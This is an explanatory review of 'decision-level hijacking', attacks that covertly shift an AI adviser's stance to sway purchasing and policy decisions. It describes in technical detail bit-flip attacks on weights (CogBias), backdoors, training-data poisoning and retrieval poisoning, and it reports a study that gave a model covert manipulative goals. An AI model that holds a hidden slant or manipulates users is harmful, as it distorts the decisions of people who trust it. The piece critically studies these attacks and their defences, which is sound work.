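# Decision-level hijacking: steering human decisions by manipulating an AI adviser's stance

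## What decision-level hijacking is

Decision-level hijacking is a threat to people who ask a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, for advice before making a decision. The attacker changes the model's position on a topic and never contacts its users. The users ask their questions as usual and read answers that lean the way the attacker wants. If the attack works, some of them decide differently than they otherwise would have.

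Yan, Wang and colleagues introduced the term "decision-level hijacking" in July 2026, in *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*. It describes threats in which an attacker manipulates a model's "cognitive stance" to indirectly influence the people who act on its answers. By stance they mean a systematic tendency on a specific issue, such as favouring one brand or doubting a scientific consensus. Their own attack flips a few bits in a computer's memory while the model is running, but the definition would also cover a doctored instruction or a planted document that changed the model's stance.

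Yan and colleagues tested their attack only on models, so the study doesn't measure its effect on human decisions. They attacked three models on two topics, Coca-Cola against Pepsi and climate change, and a second program rated each answer from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favourable). Across 78 test prompts, they counted the attack as successful when the rating moved by more than 0.2 in the intended direction. Their introduction states that a model's stance is "transmitted to human decision makers without modification", but they cite other work for this and did not test it. The claim is hard to believe as a general rule, since people often discount advice.

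Suppose a purchasing manager has to choose between two pump suppliers, A and B. The offers are close. A is a little cheaper, but B promises faster repairs. She pastes both into her firm's AI assistant and asks which is better. Normally the assistant would answer that it depends on how much a stopped machine costs her. But someone who wants B to win has tampered with the assistant, so it answers that B is the safer choice and that A's low price is a warning sign.

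### What shapes the answer

The manager sees her question and the reply, but not the other things that shape the reply. The model's weights are the stored numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it behaves. Some developers publish these weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator (whoever runs the assistant) puts before every conversation. Many business assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store or the web for passages related to the question and the model answers from the results. If the store contains a glowing review of B, the review may well end up in the answer.

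A stance is a tendency, so a single answer can't show it. One recommendation of B may only mean that B is the better supplier. To find out whether the assistant favors one supplier, someone would have to ask about A and B many times in different words and compare the answers with those from a copy that hasn't been manipulated.

### From access to decision

For the attack to change which pumps the firm buys, four things have to happen in order.

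1. The attacker gains access to something that shapes the answers. The access, or at least its effect, has to last until the manager asks her question. A system prompt that the vendor rewrites every week is a poor place to hide a preference.
2. The model's stance changes. It has to change on the right topic and under most wordings, while everything else stays normal. If the assistant started recommending B for the office catering, someone would switch it off. Yan and colleagues measured this link.
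3. The changed stance appears in the advice. Here the details of the question matter a lot. Yan and colleagues used short, general prompts of the "which tastes better?" sort, whereas the manager has pasted in two detailed offers, and the figures in them may outweigh a vague preference for B. She might also ask for a table of prices, which leaves a preference little room to show itself.
4. The person decides differently. She has to read the advice, give it some weight, and be close enough to the fence for that weight to matter. If she would have picked B anyway, the attack achieved nothing. If the firm requires a second signature, the second person has to go along too.

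The last link involves comparing what she chose with what she would have chosen with an honest adviser. Nobody can make that comparison for a single purchase, and only experiments that give different advice to comparable groups can estimate the difference.

The probabilities of these conditions multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker certainly has access, that the slant shows up in 80% of the relevant answers, and that one in ten managers who read a slanted answer switches supplier. Then the attack changes 8% of purchases. A high success rate on the model is therefore fairly weak evidence of a large effect on decisions. Still, 8% of close calls across several hundred buyers would be worth a great deal to B, and a single altered model can advise all of them. The errors would also all favor B, so a colleague who consults the same assistant offers no independent check. *Could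 AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, raises a similar worry that involves no attacker, which is that apparent consensus among officials may only reflect similar questions put to similar chatbots.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

People use the words persuasion, manipulation and deception loosely, but the differences matter for judging a slanted adviser. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately gets around or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The study treats coercion, which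 forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging, which changes how the options are arranged, as separate categories.

In the pump example, an assistant that openly promotes B and gives B's true repair record is persuading the manager. It is manipulating the manager if it exploits their fear of being blamed for a cheap purchase, and deceiving them if it falsely claims that A has no repair service. The Coca-Cola tests produced something close to deception. When Yan and colleagues asked an attacked model which brand was more environmentally friendly, it praised Coca-Cola's packaging and claimed that Pepsi had adopted no relevant strategies.

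By Akbulut and colleagues' definitions, a slanted adviser can be harmful even if every sentence is true, because rational persuasion requires a transparent goal and the user doesn't know the adviser's goal. One of their experimental conditions closely matches this case. They gave the model a covert goal and also instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

They also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. A manager who receives manipulative advice and ignores it has suffered only the first kind. Decision-level hijacking is meant to change the outcome, so counting manipulative sentences in a model's answers can't show whether it worked.

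### Neighbouring problems

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The user usually wants that output. In decision-level hijacking, the user wants honest advice, and the output, such as a preference for one pump maker, looks harmless and doesn't trigger safety filters.

Ordinary misinformation reaches people directly, as false claims they read or hear. A slanted AI adviser may make no false claims, and the person has chosen to consult it. The two overlap when someone publishes false pages hoping that a model will retrieve them.

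Unintended bias is harder to separate from hijacking, because the reader of the answer can't tell the difference. AlgorithmWatch tried the kind of prompts that government officials might write, and in one test changed only the German politician whom the prompt addressed, from the centre-left to the centre-right. The chatbot reversed its answer about which policy the evidence "most strongly supports", although the prompt had repeatedly asked for an evidence-based reply. This didn't happen every time, and in some cases the chatbot noted that the prompt was pushing it towards a conclusion. AlgorithmWatch also cites the American tariffs of April 2025. Observers traced the rates to a formula that several chatbots give for "solving" trade deficits, though AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove the connection. Neither case is hijacking, because neither involves an attacker, but both show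 that an untouched model is not a neutral starting point. An attacker's effect is therefore any shift beyond the model's existing lean.

Finally, some researchers use similar terms for attacks on software that makes decisions without a person. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) studied Jev, a model that picks an action from a fixed list instead of writing text. Malicious instructions hidden in the material Jev read raised the probability of the attacker's chosen action by 0.043 on average, but Jev selected that action in only 1.8% of 510 cases. *Nudge the Judge* (2026) covers "program decision hijacking" in applications built around Jev, such as those where it judges which parts of a conversation to keep. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses "decision hijacking" for passages written so that a language model ranks them first.

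None of these needs a human reader, but they can still be a step in decision-level hijacking if the rigged ranking determines which documents the manager's assistant reads. Yan and colleagues don't keep the distinction clear, since one of their motivating examples is a shopping agent that completes purchases for its user. An agent that buys the pumps on its own removes the fourth link, so evidence about how people take advice doesn't apply to it.

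### Who might try it

Yan and colleagues consider an attacker who can corrupt the memory of the machine on which the model runs, either a rented server that the attacker shares with the victim or a device such as a phone or a car. They dismiss attacks through training or model distribution as impractical, on the grounds that most applications use official releases that outsiders can't touch. That may be right about weights. It has no bearing on system prompts and document stores, and several plausible attackers would start there:

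- The seller, here supplier B, controls its own offer, its website and whatever it can get others to publish. That could be enough if the assistant reads any of it. Qian and colleagues found that content providers could push their own passages up a model's ranking, and that stronger models were more vulnerable.
- A competitor of the buying firm, who would like it to end up with bad pumps, can't submit an offer. It can plant public documents, and if the firm runs a downloadable model on rented servers, it could try for space on the same machine.
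- A state can do the same things with more money and patience. Where it has legal power over a developer or a cloud company, it might also reach the training data or the weights.
- An insider at the firm or its software vendor can edit the system prompt, add a file to the document store or swap the model for another. This is probably the cheapest route.
- The operator doesn't have to break in anywhere, because it writes the system prompt. Akbulut and colleagues gave their model its covert goals in exactly this way.

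The operator is entitled to configure its own product, so "attacker" is an awkward word for it. A vendor that discloses a commission from B is advertising, but it becomes a hijacker if it slants the assistant without telling the user.

### How often people ask a model before deciding

Decision-level hijacking depends on people consulting models before they choose, and the evidence that they do is much weaker than the headlines suggest. Much of it measures drafting, or use of any kind, rather than advice. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) divides the uses of models in policymaking into collecting material, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting text. A slanted stance can influence a person's judgement through the first three. In pure drafting the author has already decided what to say, although in practice the model's draft often adds arguments.

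The largest survey of firms, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), measures AI use. It covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds regularly used AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Surveys that ask about advice show much heavier reliance on AI, and two of the best-known come from companies that sell software. In an SAP survey reported by Fortune (2025), 74% of executives had more confidence in AI than in colleagues or friends for business advice, and 44% deferred to its reasoning over their own insights. The market research agency 3Gem questioned 200 British business leaders. Wilkins's *Study Finds That Execs Are Already Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI* reports that 62% used AI for most decisions, 46% relied on it more than on colleagues' advice, and 140 had second-guessed their own ideas when AI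 disagreed. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* (2026) attributes the same figures to the technology firm Confluent. It's hard to see how AI could inform most of an executive's decisions in an hour and a half a week, unless the consultations are very brief or these 200 leaders are very unusual.

The workplace-research company Charter surveyed 5,002 workers in 2026. A third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). Everyone in the sample already used AI, so the share among all managers is presumably lower. The gap still matters here because managers choose suppliers.

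For government, the most relevant figure comes from a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and now level with experts and web searches. This is close to what an attacker would want to know, though it depends on what people are willing to admit.

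AI use is easier to trace in drafting than in advice. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* used detection software to estimate that AI drafted one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates. In the US Congress, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes staff who use chatbots for speeches, hearing questions and draft amendments, including one who pasted a chatbot's answer, with its time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill. But these counts don't measure how often politicians get advice from AI, and they may miss it altogether. Software that scans speeches would not detect, for example, that Scott Reid, a Canadian MP quoted in CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), asked an AI tool in the middle of question period which rule a heckler was breaking.

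Ministers' use of chatbots is even harder to establish. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice, and a freedom-of-information request by New Scientist revealed seven of his questions. AlgorithmWatch notes that the government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that his successor, Liz Kendall, has not used chatbots for ministerial business. Such statements can reveal little about a minister's actual use, as a German case shows. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, told Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, mainly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives it loose ideas, asks it to order them and add two or three more, thinks, and repeats the process four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for the prompts,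 it replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister.

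## Changing the stance stored in the model's weights

An attacker who changes a model's weights can leave the system prompt and the documents alone, because the preference stays with that copy of the model wherever it is used. The three main methods are planting text in a developer's training data, fine-tuning a finished model (training it a little further on chosen examples), and altering the weights in the memory of the machine that runs the model. CogBias, the attack that Yan and colleagues published together with the term decision-level hijacking, alters the weights in memory.

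### How CogBias chooses its bits

A computer stores each weight as a short string of bits, and flipping one bit changes the weight, sometimes by a lot. On some memory chips, a program can flip bits that don't belong to it by reading neighbouring rows of memory very rapidly, a fault known as Rowhammer. Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker can flip a handful of bits this way, and has worked out which public model the victim runs and downloaded the same one. The attacker then uses that copy to choose the bits offline.

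The choice needs a number that rises when the answers lean the right way. CogBias gets it from a classifier, the program that rates the answers. Write Φ(y, A) for the rating of an answer y towards Coca-Cola and Φ(y, B) for its rating towards Pepsi. On a prompt x that compares the two, a model with weights θ scores

$$d(x;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\Phi(y,A) - \Phi(y,B)\right]$$

where E is the average over the answers that the model might give. The attack looks for a set of flips Δ, at most K of them, that raises this score as far as possible above that of the original weights θ₀:

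$$\max_{|\Delta|\le K}\ \left[d(\theta_0+\delta_\Delta) - d(\theta_0)\right]$$

Here δ_Δ is the change that the flips make to the weights. The model has billions of weights, too many to try every combination, so CogBias uses gradients, which estimate how much the score would move if each weight changed slightly. A language model writes by picking one word at a time, and gradients can't be calculated through these all-or-nothing picks. CogBias therefore gives the classifier a blend of all the candidate words, weighted by their probabilities, so that a small change in a weight slightly changes the blend and therefore the rating.

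A search that chased only this score could end up with a model that praises Coca-Cola when someone asks about fractions. To prevent this, CogBias minimises a weighted sum of five penalties on the altered weights θ′:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') = \lambda_1 L_{\text{sent}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{entropy}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{stealth}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{robust}} + \lambda_5 L_{\text{sparse}}$$

- L_sent is the average of max(0, m − d(x; θ′)). It penalises answers that fall short of a target score m and ignores any excess.
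- L_entropy grows when repeated answers to the same question get widely scattered ratings.
- L_stealth measures how far the model's word probabilities on unrelated prompts drift from the original's.
- L_robust is the largest change in the score when someone rewords the question.
- L_sparse is the total size of the changes to the weights.

The method ranks the bits by the gradient of this sum, then searches combinations of the top-ranked ones to choose the final set. When Yan and colleagues dropped the stealth penalty, the model's general ability fell to 0.16 of the level the full method preserved.

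### Results on three models

Yan and colleagues tested CogBias on three downloadable models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral's Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The table gives the share of test prompts that passed the 0.2 threshold.

| Model | Coca-Cola against Pepsi: attacked | No attack | Climate change: attacked | No attack |
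|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6% | 12.8% | 80.8% | 10.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.8% | 15.4% | 71.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.8% | 10.3% | 59.0% | 9.0% |

The untouched models score above zero because their answers are partly random, so the same question asked twice can get ratings more than 0.2 apart. The attack itself therefore adds between 50 and 72 percentage points. On the 3B model, the average rating of Coca-Cola rose by 0.58 and that of Pepsi fell by 0.61, on a scale with a range of two points. When asked to compare the sweetness of the two drinks, the original model wrote that they contain similar amounts of sugar, while the attacked model wrote that Coca-Cola tastes better and Pepsi is bland.

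The attack's success rate fell as the models got bigger, on both topics. The three models differ in more than size, so the trend may be a coincidence, but it matters because the leading models of 2026 are far larger than 14B. Many of them are also closed, so attackers outside the company don't have the weights they need to choose bits offline. The paper's conclusion reports an 85.0% success rate for "three models", but only the smallest reached it.

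Changing the 3B model took twelve bit flips, nine of them in its attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. Twelve random flips had a success rate of 19.3%, so the choice of bits matters. The side effects were small. Ratings of 14 other brands moved by 0.021 on average, the model's ability to predict ordinary text changed by 0.06%, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed. Rewording the questions didn't reverse the preference. But Yan and colleagues ran these checks only on the 3B model and only for the soft drinks, so we don't know how normally the other two models, or any model with a shifted view on climate, would behave.

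### What the success rate leaves open

The same classifier seems to have both guided the attack and scored the results. Yan and colleagues describe one frozen classifier per topic and no second judge, human or machine. A search optimized against a classifier may exploit its mistakes, and then the rating moves further than a human reader's impression would. A few human raters could have shown whether this happened. The printed answers about soft drinks suggest that much of the shift is real, since "bland" is not a neutral description.

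The climate examples are less convincing. Asked whether climate action will affect the economy, the original model wrote about green jobs, while the attacked model wrote about the costs and farm losses that climate change brings. The second answer doesn't address the question, but it hardly expresses scepticism about climate change. Results on only two topics also give limited support for general claims.

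Yan and colleagues' algorithm adds the bit flips to the weights arithmetically, in software, and they describe no flip in actual hardware. To argue that attackers could flip the bits in practice, they cite earlier Rowhammer demonstrations on Android phones, across networks and between customers of a shared server. But flipping twelve particular bits in another program's memory is harder than flipping just any bit, because only certain cells on a chip are vulnerable and the chosen bits have to be stored in them. The experiments support the claim that a few changed numbers can shift a small model's stance, but they provide little evidence about whether an outsider could make those changes on a rented machine.

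Yan and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, only a few bits are sensitive, meaning that flipping one moves the score by more than some threshold. They assume that the score's curvature is a sum of r pieces that each involve at most s weights, that r and s are both tiny compared with the size of the model, and that the gradient is zero for every weight outside those pieces. A further condition keeps higher-order effects small. Flipping the bits of a weight outside the pieces can then hardly move the score, because the score has neither slope nor curvature with respect to that weight. The model therefore has at most s × r × b sensitive bits, where b is the number of bits per weight.

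The proof looks sound, but it assumes that only a few weights affect the score, which is nearly the same as its conclusion that only a few bits do. Yan and colleagues report no check that a real language model meets the proof's conditions, and it would be surprising if one did, since most weights in a trained network have some gradient. The result is also only an upper limit on the number of sensitive bits, so it would hold for a model with none and can't show that the attack is possible. The comparison with random flips is much better evidence of that.

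Someone who can replace the model file can use a simpler method, which is to fine-tune the model. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the same 3B model on 300 slanted examples using LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights. The attack succeeded on 89.6% of prompts, slightly more than CogBias. CogBias needs no training examples and no access to the model file, but an insider or a software vendor already has that access.

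### Earlier attacks on stance

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model, usually one that appears only in certain conditions. Before Yan and colleagues' paper, at least two others had used backdoors to target a language model's stance. Yan and colleagues don't cite them and write, incorrectly, that no existing backdoor has done this.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, trained a news summariser to be positive whenever an article mentioned a chosen name. The share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3% when the name appeared and stayed at about 40% when it didn't. The summaries overlapped with human-written ones almost as much as before. They attached a frozen sentiment classifier to the model's output and fed it blends of candidate words, which they called "pseudo-words", so that gradients could pass through. CogBias uses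 essentially the same method. Yan and colleagues stress that their own attack needs no trigger, but it differs little from the spinning attack, where the trigger is the name of the subject, which users type anyway. A model altered by CogBias also behaves normally until someone brings up the target topic.

Two years later, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) developed a version of the attack for chatbots that follow instructions, described in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. (Jun Yan, the lead author, is not the Yu Yan who led CogBias.) They wanted a model to behave as if every question about a topic ended with a hidden instruction, such as to describe Joe Biden negatively. They replaced some of the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, an early open chatbot, with questions about Biden and slanted answers. The instruction itself did not appear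 in the data. With 52 slanted examples, 0.1% of the total, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40%.

At 520 examples, the share for Biden was 44.5%. For the company OpenAI it rose from 6% to 72%, but for abortion only from 10% to 32%. Yan, Yadav and colleagues suspect that a model's view is easier to override when its original training data contained little about the subject. If so, an obscure pump supplier is a better target than Coca-Cola. Answers to general questions stayed as good as before, but GPT-4's quality rating for the answers on Biden dropped from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, so a careful judge could detect the loss of quality. Human readers might not notice the slant, since the researchers found it hard to spot without looking things up.

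The researchers also gave a commercial model, GPT-3.5, the same treatment through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to developers, and 29% of its answers on Biden were negative, against 0.5% for a clean copy. A vendor that builds an assistant on a customised model could do the same without breaking into anything, and would have a reason to prefer this to a slanted system prompt, which can leak or show up in logs.

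CogBias is still new in using bit flips to change a model's stance on a whole topic, though earlier work partly anticipated it. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), by the same lead author, had already claimed to produce "targeted semantic biases" by flipping a single bit. However, it aimed to make models generally flawed or malicious, and its method scored only 18% to 36% in the CogBias tests. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) changed the answers to selected prompts with fewer than 50 bit flips and had little effect on answers to unrelated prompts.

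### Poisoning the training data

Fine-tuning data contains thousands of examples, and a developer can read some of them. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses trillions of words, mostly copied from the web. An attacker who plants a preference at this stage could reach everybody who uses the model or anything built on it.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether such a preference would survive the usual chatbot training, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch, and 0.1% of the training text was chats they had invented. In these chats the assistant always preferred one product, such as HP printers over Epson ones, or always got a fact wrong. After the chatbot training, the models still leaned towards the planted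 option more than models trained without these chats did, and one claimed that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

The same chatbot training largely removed a different planted behaviour, complying with harmful requests. This makes sense because safety training directly discourages harmful answers but does not deal with printers.

Two cautions apply. First, Zhang and colleagues measured which of two prepared sentences the model gave a higher probability, which is a more sensitive test than reading what it writes. Second, 0.1% of the training data is a lot of text, about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in their experiments. They argued that an attacker could manage it by editing Wikipedia at the right moments, since 6.5% of Wikipedia is open to such edits and it made up 4.3% of the training mix they studied. In a newer mix, Dolma 3, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067%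 of documents. The units differ, but the attack is probably harder to carry out this way now.

An attacker may need a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, and that this number hardly grew with the size of the model or its data. Poisoning is easy for backdoors with a rare trigger because nothing else in the data contains the trigger, but people often cite the result as proof that poisoning is easy in general. To create a preference between two well-known companies, the planted documents would have to outweigh everything else in the data about them, and I would be surprised if 250 could.

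In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a cheaper way to poison training data, posting comments on other people's web pages. They estimated that about 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl had a comment section, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that developers use to discard junk. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Automated software could do this.

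Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models learned the preference. But after ordinary chatbot training, the larger models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, kept less than 15% of the effect, while the smallest kept about 40%. The planted comments would also make up very little of the training data, since they average under 40 words. If a typical page has 750 words, commenting on every available page would contribute about 0.007% of the text, far below the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used. For now, comment spam seems to be a feasible way to get text into training data, but a weak way to change a model's stance.

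### What can catch a changed model

Error-correcting memory, which most servers have, stores check bits alongside each small block of data and can repair one wrong bit per block. Yan and colleagues say it struggles with multi-bit flips, but that applies only when the flips land in the same block. It would probably repair twelve flips scattered across a model's weights. The attacker would have to flip several bits in one block to get past it, which is harder. Yan and colleagues didn't test CogBias against such memory.

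A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if a single bit changes. Comparing the hash of a downloaded model with the one its developer publishes exposes a swapped or secretly fine-tuned file. It doesn't expose a bit flipped after loading, so the operator also has to recompute the hash from the weights in memory. A 14B model stored at one byte per weight takes up 14 gigabytes, and a processor that hashes two gigabytes a second can hash it in seven seconds. An attacker who wants to influence decisions for weeks would have trouble evading an hourly check. The flips also persist only until the model is reloaded from a clean file.

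Yan and colleagues report that CogBias evades detection, but they checked this by comparing the overall statistics of the weights before and after the attack. Changing twelve bits among billions hardly affects an average, whereas any hash of the weights would have revealed the change.

Checking a model file's hash does not protect against poisoned training data, because the developer's official file already contains the slant. Filtering the data helps more. Yan, Yadav and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training example and discarded the low-rated ones, which removed most of the planted examples in most settings. The slant fell to about the level of a clean model in three of their six stance tests and shrank in the other three. Asking the finished model to avoid bias was much less effective. It had almost no effect on the 7B model, and on GPT-3.5 it cut negative answers about Biden from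 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

The filter worked because slanted answers that don't quite fit their questions look like bad examples. A cleverer attacker can avoid this by using examples that fit. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the attacker supplies 52,000 examples that teach the model to be concise, as advertised, while also steering its sentiment towards a chosen target. The paper, subtitled "Data Poisoning can Survive Data-Level Defences", tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It assumes the laboratory filters the data beforehand and audits the model afterwards.

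Such an audit looks for an undisclosed preference or aim, and the main difficulty is knowing where to look. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built an early one that only needs to query the model. It inserts candidate names into ordinary texts, one at a time, and flags any name that changes the output unusually strongly. Given 40 company names, it picked out the right one, Twitter, in all three manipulated models they tried. It also gave Facebook a high score in one case, probably because the two names are similar. The result is encouraging, but three models is a tiny sample, each had about 140 million weights, and the audit works only if the right name is on the list. An attacker can train the model to react less to the name, but that also weakens the slant.

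An auditor can test the wrong tasks as well as the wrong names. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) deals with an attacker who plants content in only one kind of task, such as summarising. An auditor who asks such a model direct questions about suppliers A and B could find nothing wrong, while the manager who asks it to summarise their offers would still get a slanted summary.

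## Changing what the model reads or is told to do

An attacker who can't change a model's weights can still alter the text the model works from, by publishing documents the assistant finds or by editing its system prompt. In some systems, an ordinary user can type text that changes the answers other people receive. These attacks don't require a memory fault or a training run, so far more people could try them.

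### From the document store to the answer

A RAG system builds an answer in three steps: retrieval, ranking and answering. In the retrieval step, a program called the retriever converts the question and every passage in the document store into embeddings, lists of numbers that roughly represent their meaning. It compares a question q with a passage d by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

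$$\text{score}(q,d) = E(q)\cdot E(d)$$

where E is the embedding. The system then ranks the passages by score and gives the top few, usually three or five in the studies below, to the model, which writes the answer.

Outsiders can often change the store, because many stores take in web pages, wiki articles, uploads or suppliers' files. They usually can't change the retriever, the cut-off or the model. They can word a passage so that it scores higher and choose what the model will read if the passage is retrieved. If the cut-off is five, a passage in sixth place has no effect, so a small gain in rank can matter a lot.

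Developers want the model to stick to the passages so that it doesn't invent facts. But Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that the more faithfully a model follows its sources, the more likely it is to repeat their balance of opinion. Standard tests don't catch a one-sided answer because they check whether the passages support each claim in it. An accurate summary of five pages praising supplier B would pass.

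### What each attack requires

*FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that raises the rank of pages that already hold the opinion the attacker wants. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that spreads a few pages over many related questions. Yang, Dong and colleagues study "stance poisoning", in which the attacker adds documents that are true but one-sided. The Ghostwriter attack, from *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), puts invented evidence directly into the model's input.

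| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Planted text | Models that wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlippedRAG | Unlimited questions to the assistant and a few editable pages among its sources | 3 to 10 pages, each with a short added phrase | Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-13B, Mixtral-8x7B |
| DiscourseFlip | A few editable pages among the sources and a substitute system to practise on | 10 pages for a whole topic | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B |
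| Stance poisoning | A way to add documents to the store | 2 to 7 documents per topic | Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-31B, Kimi-K2.6, Llama-4-Maverick |
| Ghostwriter | Control over text that enters the model's input directly, such as the system prompt | One invented passage and an instruction to use it | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and six others |

Supplier B could attempt any of the first three from its own website, if the assistant reads that site. The full form of Ghostwriter requires access to the input, through an insider, a vendor or some other route.

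### Raising the rank of chosen pages

The FlippedRAG attacker doesn't know how the retriever scores pages, so the attack starts by building a copy of it. Chen and colleagues got the target system to repeat the passages it had retrieved for many questions, then trained a small open model to rank passages in a similar way. Extracting passages may work on commercial products too, since ChatGPT with web search reproduced its source passages exactly when they tried it in March 2025. They then used the copy to search for a short phrase that raises a page's score when placed at the start and still reads fairly naturally.

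The tests used 30 controversial questions from ProCon, a website that collects arguments for and against public policies, and a store of about 500,000 documents. Depending on the model and the retriever, the attack moved the answer to the side the attacker wanted for 30% to 57% of the questions. The average shift was about 0.46 on a scale from 0 (against) to 2 (in favour). Without an attack, asking the same question twice changed the stance in 7% to 10% of cases, so randomness explains only a small part of the effect. The attack worked less often against the newest retriever tested, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, with success rates between 30% and 40%.

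Chen and colleagues claim that FlippedRAG improves on earlier methods by 16.7% on average, but the best earlier method, PoisonedRAG, did about as well. PoisonedRAG has a language model write a page arguing for the side the attacker wants and pastes the question into it. With Llama-3, it succeeded on 56.7% of questions when the target was support and 66.7% when the target was opposition. FlippedRAG succeeded on 53.3% for opposition and either 53.3% or 63.3% for support; the paper's tables give different figures for support. The test used 30 questions, so a difference of ten percentage points is three questions. FlippedRAG's advantage is that its pages look more like ordinary ones, which makes them harder to filter out.

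### Spreading a few pages over many questions

FlippedRAG requires the attacker to guess the question. The purchasing manager might ask about repair contracts, the cost of a stopped machine or how long pump seals last, rather than asking "A or B?" DiscourseFlip targets this wider set of questions. Gong and colleagues have a language model list topics related to a main topic, about 146 on average, with one test question for each.

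They treat the choice of pages as a coverage problem. Let N be the set of related questions, and let S(p) be the questions for which page p both gets retrieved and moves the answer to the wanted side. With at most M pages, the attack looks for the set P that solves

$$\max_{|P|\le M}\ \frac{1}{|N|}\left|\bigcup_{p\in P} S(p)\right|$$

Two pages that change the same answer count only once, so each new page should reach new questions. An exact solution would take too long to compute, so the method groups the questions by how much their search results overlap and how their topics relate logically. A language model then drafts a page for one group, tests it on a substitute model, and extends it to neighbouring groups as long as it still works for the earlier ones. A final edit makes the page easier to retrieve. On the political topics, leaving out that edit cut the share of questions reached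 from 33% to 16%.

Gong and colleagues tested DiscourseFlip on 40 main topics, with 5,843 questions and about 680,000 passages from web searches. With the BGE retriever and Llama-3.1, ten planted pages moved 27.1% of answers towards support and 32.5% towards opposition. The best earlier attacks moved 11.0% and 14.6%. The paper's text compares the 27.1% with 9.0%, but its table includes the 11.0% result. By their measure, the average stance shifted by 16.7% towards support and 25.6% towards opposition. With Qwen's retriever, which is more resistant to the attack, DiscourseFlip moved only 12% to 14% of answers.

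Some of those movements are noise. In tests of Topic-FlipRAG, one of the earlier attacks, Qwen's retriever returned a planted page for only 0.7% of questions, but 4.5% of the answers counted as moved. At least 3.8 points of that can't come from the planted text, and DiscourseFlip's 12% probably includes a similar amount of noise. Both answering models were also small versions modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary assistant.

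Gong and colleagues report that DiscourseFlip needs 6.8 documents per 100 target questions, against 500 for FlippedRAG. The 6.8 appears to be ten documents divided by 146 questions, which counts every question the attack targets, whether or not the answer changes. Per 100 changed answers, DiscourseFlip needs roughly 25 documents with the BGE retriever and 55 with Qwen's. FlippedRAG would need about 1,000, if it used five documents per question and succeeded half the time. On that estimate, DiscourseFlip needs 20 to 40 times fewer documents, rather than the 74 times fewer implied by the reported figures. An attacker who cares about one known question is probably better off with FlippedRAG, which changes a larger share of the answers it targets.

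### True documents from one side

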